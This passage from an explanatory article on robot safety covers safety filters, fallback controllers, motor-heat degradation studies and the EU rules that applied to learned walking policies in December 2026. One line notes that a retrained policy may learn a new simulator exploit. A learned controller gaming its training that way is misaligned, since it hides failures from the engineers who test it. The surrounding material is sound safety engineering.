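$$v \le \alpha\,(d - 0.5)$$

With α at one per second, a robot 1.3 metres from the wall may approach it at up to 0.8 metres per second. If a navigation program commands 1.2 metres per second, the filter lowers the command to 0.8 before it reaches the walking policy. At 0.6 metres from the wall, the limit is 0.1 metres per second.

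This calculation assumes that the robot changes speed instantly. If it continues at 1.2 metres per second for another 0.3 seconds, it covers 36 centimetres, almost half of its 80-centimetre margin. People may also move towards the robot. If someone 1.3 metres away approaches at one metre per second, the same condition requires the robot to back away at 0.2 metres per second, which it may not be able to do safely.

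The guarantee also depends on the sensors and on the model of the robot's motion. A depth camera that sees through a glass door gives the wrong d. If the engineer takes the floor friction from the training simulator, the filter and the policy share an error, so the filter will let the robot brake too late on the same floor where the policy fails.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

Another option is to run a simpler controller alongside the learned one and have a monitoring program switch to it when something looks wrong. Engineers can often prove that a simple controller will keep the robot safe if it takes over within a certain range of states. The monitoring program has to switch before the robot leaves that range.

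For a controller that only stands still, balance theory gives a convenient approximation of the range. If the centre of mass is x metres ahead of the ankle and moves forward at speed v, the robot can stop without taking a step only if

$$x + v\sqrt{l/g} \le x_{\text{toe}}$$

where x_toe is the distance from the ankle to the front of the foot. With a toe distance of 12 centimetres and a centre of mass two centimetres ahead of the ankle, the limit is 0.37 metres per second. At 0.5 metres per second, the left side is about 15 centimetres, so the robot will tip over its toes unless it takes a step.

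At a normal walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, switching to the standing controller would therefore make the robot fall. Either the fallback must be able to take several steps, which makes the proof harder, or the robot must walk slowly enough to need only one step, which makes it less useful.

The proof applies to a mathematical model that assumes a flat floor and feet that don't slip. On a wet floor, the simple controller may fail for the same reason as the policy. A monitoring program can also miss the problem. A policy that slowly overheats a knee keeps the robot balanced, so a balance check would never trigger a switch to the simple controller.

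### Why passing the tests once is not enough

A robot that passed every stage in the morning may behave differently after an hour's work. In September, Sagar and Senanayake (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, measured this on an SO-101 arm that had to lift an object. They heated its joints by making it work under load, then ran the same policy with and without a correction for the state of the motors:

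| Motor temperature | Policy alone | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45 °C | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Shoulder above 50 °C | 15 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Shoulder and wrist above 50 °C | 14 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

A small neural network computes the correction from each motor's temperature, current and voltage. It can scale a command by a factor of 0.25 to 1.75 and add or subtract a small amount. When the readings are normal, it leaves commands unchanged. The policy needs no further training.

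With a hot shoulder, the correction gained two successful attempts, which is too few to show that it works. If both versions succeeded 80% of the time, the corrected one would come out at least two ahead in more than a quarter of such experiments. Across both hot conditions, there were 29 successes out of 40 without the correction and 34 out of 40 with it, a difference that could also be chance. The study gives stronger evidence that heat causes failures, because successes fell from 20 to 15 when the shoulder heated up, and chance alone would produce so large a difference only about one time in twenty.

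Their simulated tests were larger but gave mixed results. In all 18 combinations of policy and task, the correction raised average success under heat, high current and low voltage. But it lowered success in some individual conditions, including for one lifting policy whose success at low voltage fell from 45% to 40%. In a separate comparison, retraining with domain randomization gave no average improvement over the original policy.

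The correction can also make a weakened joint hotter, because a larger command may draw more current, so the temperature limit must still override the correction. Sagar and Senanayake note that passing normal commands through unchanged doesn't establish that the arm is stable or safe under stress.

Wear takes longer to appear. Sagar and Senanayake cite a 2025 case in which a two-armed robot running OpenVLA-OFT did much worse when its developers tested it again several weeks after training. The developers, who knew the robot best, attributed the drop to wear in a few joints and did not claim that the controller had exploited a simulator.

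Repeating the hanging replay every week or so is an easy way to notice such changes. The commands and the load are the same each time, so a joint that needs 20% more current than on the first day has probably gained friction, and one that pauses longer when it reverses may have worn gears. The motors need to be at a similar temperature each time, or the effects of heat will be mistaken for wear. The Machinery Regulation also requires manufacturers to state which parts wear out, how often to inspect them and when to replace them.

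The replay can't detect a change of floor, but the robot can log how far its feet slide at each step and slow down or stop when they slide farther than in the accepted tests. An operator should repeat the tethered and empty-area stages for a new surface, a heavier load or a replacement motor. A new version of the policy should start again from the hanging replay, even if it scores higher in simulation, because it may have learned a new exploit during further training.

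### What the rules required in December 2026

Three documents matter most for a walking robot in a European factory. None of them appears to explicitly require evidence that a training simulator is accurate, based on their published scopes and the Machinery Regulation's rules on control systems and documentation.

| Document | Status | Robots covered | Learned control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | Published | Industrial robots | Not mentioned in its scope |
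| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 | Industrial robots that must balance | Not mentioned in the draft's scope |
| Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Most machinery sold or put into use in the EU | Rules for "self-evolving" behaviour and for control systems in general |

According to ISO (2025), ISO 10218-1 covers safe design, risk reduction and information for users. It doesn't apply where the public has access. The standard treats the robot as an incomplete machine, to which someone else will add tools and a workplace, and a second part covers that integration. According to BSI, the British standards body, neither part addresses the risks of a robot that moves around, and the existing standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that need active control to balance.

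ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap for legged and other self-balancing robots. It will apply in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, but not to robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. A second part, on integrating such robots into a workplace, is planned. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project begun in March 2026 to adopt the first part as a European and German standard. Until ISO 25785-1 is final, manufacturers have no finished ISO standard written for the power-cut problem.

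#### The Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive without a transition period. According to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, machines placed on the market up to 19 January 2027 must still meet the old rules. The new law exempts machinery specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories, which probably includes some of the experimental robots described here.

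For any machine it covers, errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations. This requirement applies to learned policies as well as hand-written programs. Compliance is hard to show for a neural network alone, so manufacturers have a practical reason to add simple limits that they can test separately.

Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that can operate with some autonomy must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, and manufacturers must keep that data for a year. After an accident, these records could help investigators tell whether a motor overheated or received a bad command, but they might not include every command from a walking policy.

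It isn't clear whether a policy that stops learning before it reaches the customer counts as self-evolving. Intertek (2025), a certification company, points out that the regulation doesn't define the term. This uncertainty would apply to most of the policies described here, because engineers train them in simulation and then fix their parameters.

Machine-learning systems that perform *safety functions* and have self-evolving behaviour must go through a special assessment procedure, and it is debatable whether walking is a safety function. A manufacturer could argue that a walking policy only moves the robot, but the same policy keeps a 40-kilogram robot from falling on someone, so one could also argue that it reduces a risk. A separate fallback controller whose only job is to prevent falls fits the definition more clearly.

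The rules on stability are also hard to apply to walking robots. Machines must be stable enough not to fall over in use, and manufacturers must provide a means of anchoring them if their shape doesn't make them stable. Anchoring a humanoid would defeat its purpose. A loss of power must not create a hazard either, which is a strong reason to keep people far enough away that the robot can't fall on them.

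The closest the regulation comes to requiring simulator evidence is in its list of technical documents. If sensor data controls an autonomous machine's safety-related operations, the manufacturer must describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations and how it was developed, tested and validated. A manufacturer that relied on simulated tests would probably have to mention them, but it could describe the simulator without measuring its errors. The list also doesn't require matched trials or a repair test.

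#### The 2026 amendment

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed how the EU's AI Act applies to machinery. The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

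The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety function under the AI Act. A system must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and one intended solely for automation or better performance doesn't qualify. A manufacturer might therefore describe a walking policy as automation and keep it out of the high-risk category, even though the robot falls when the policy fails. The new machinery rules could still require evidence about simulators, but the July text leaves their details to the Commission.
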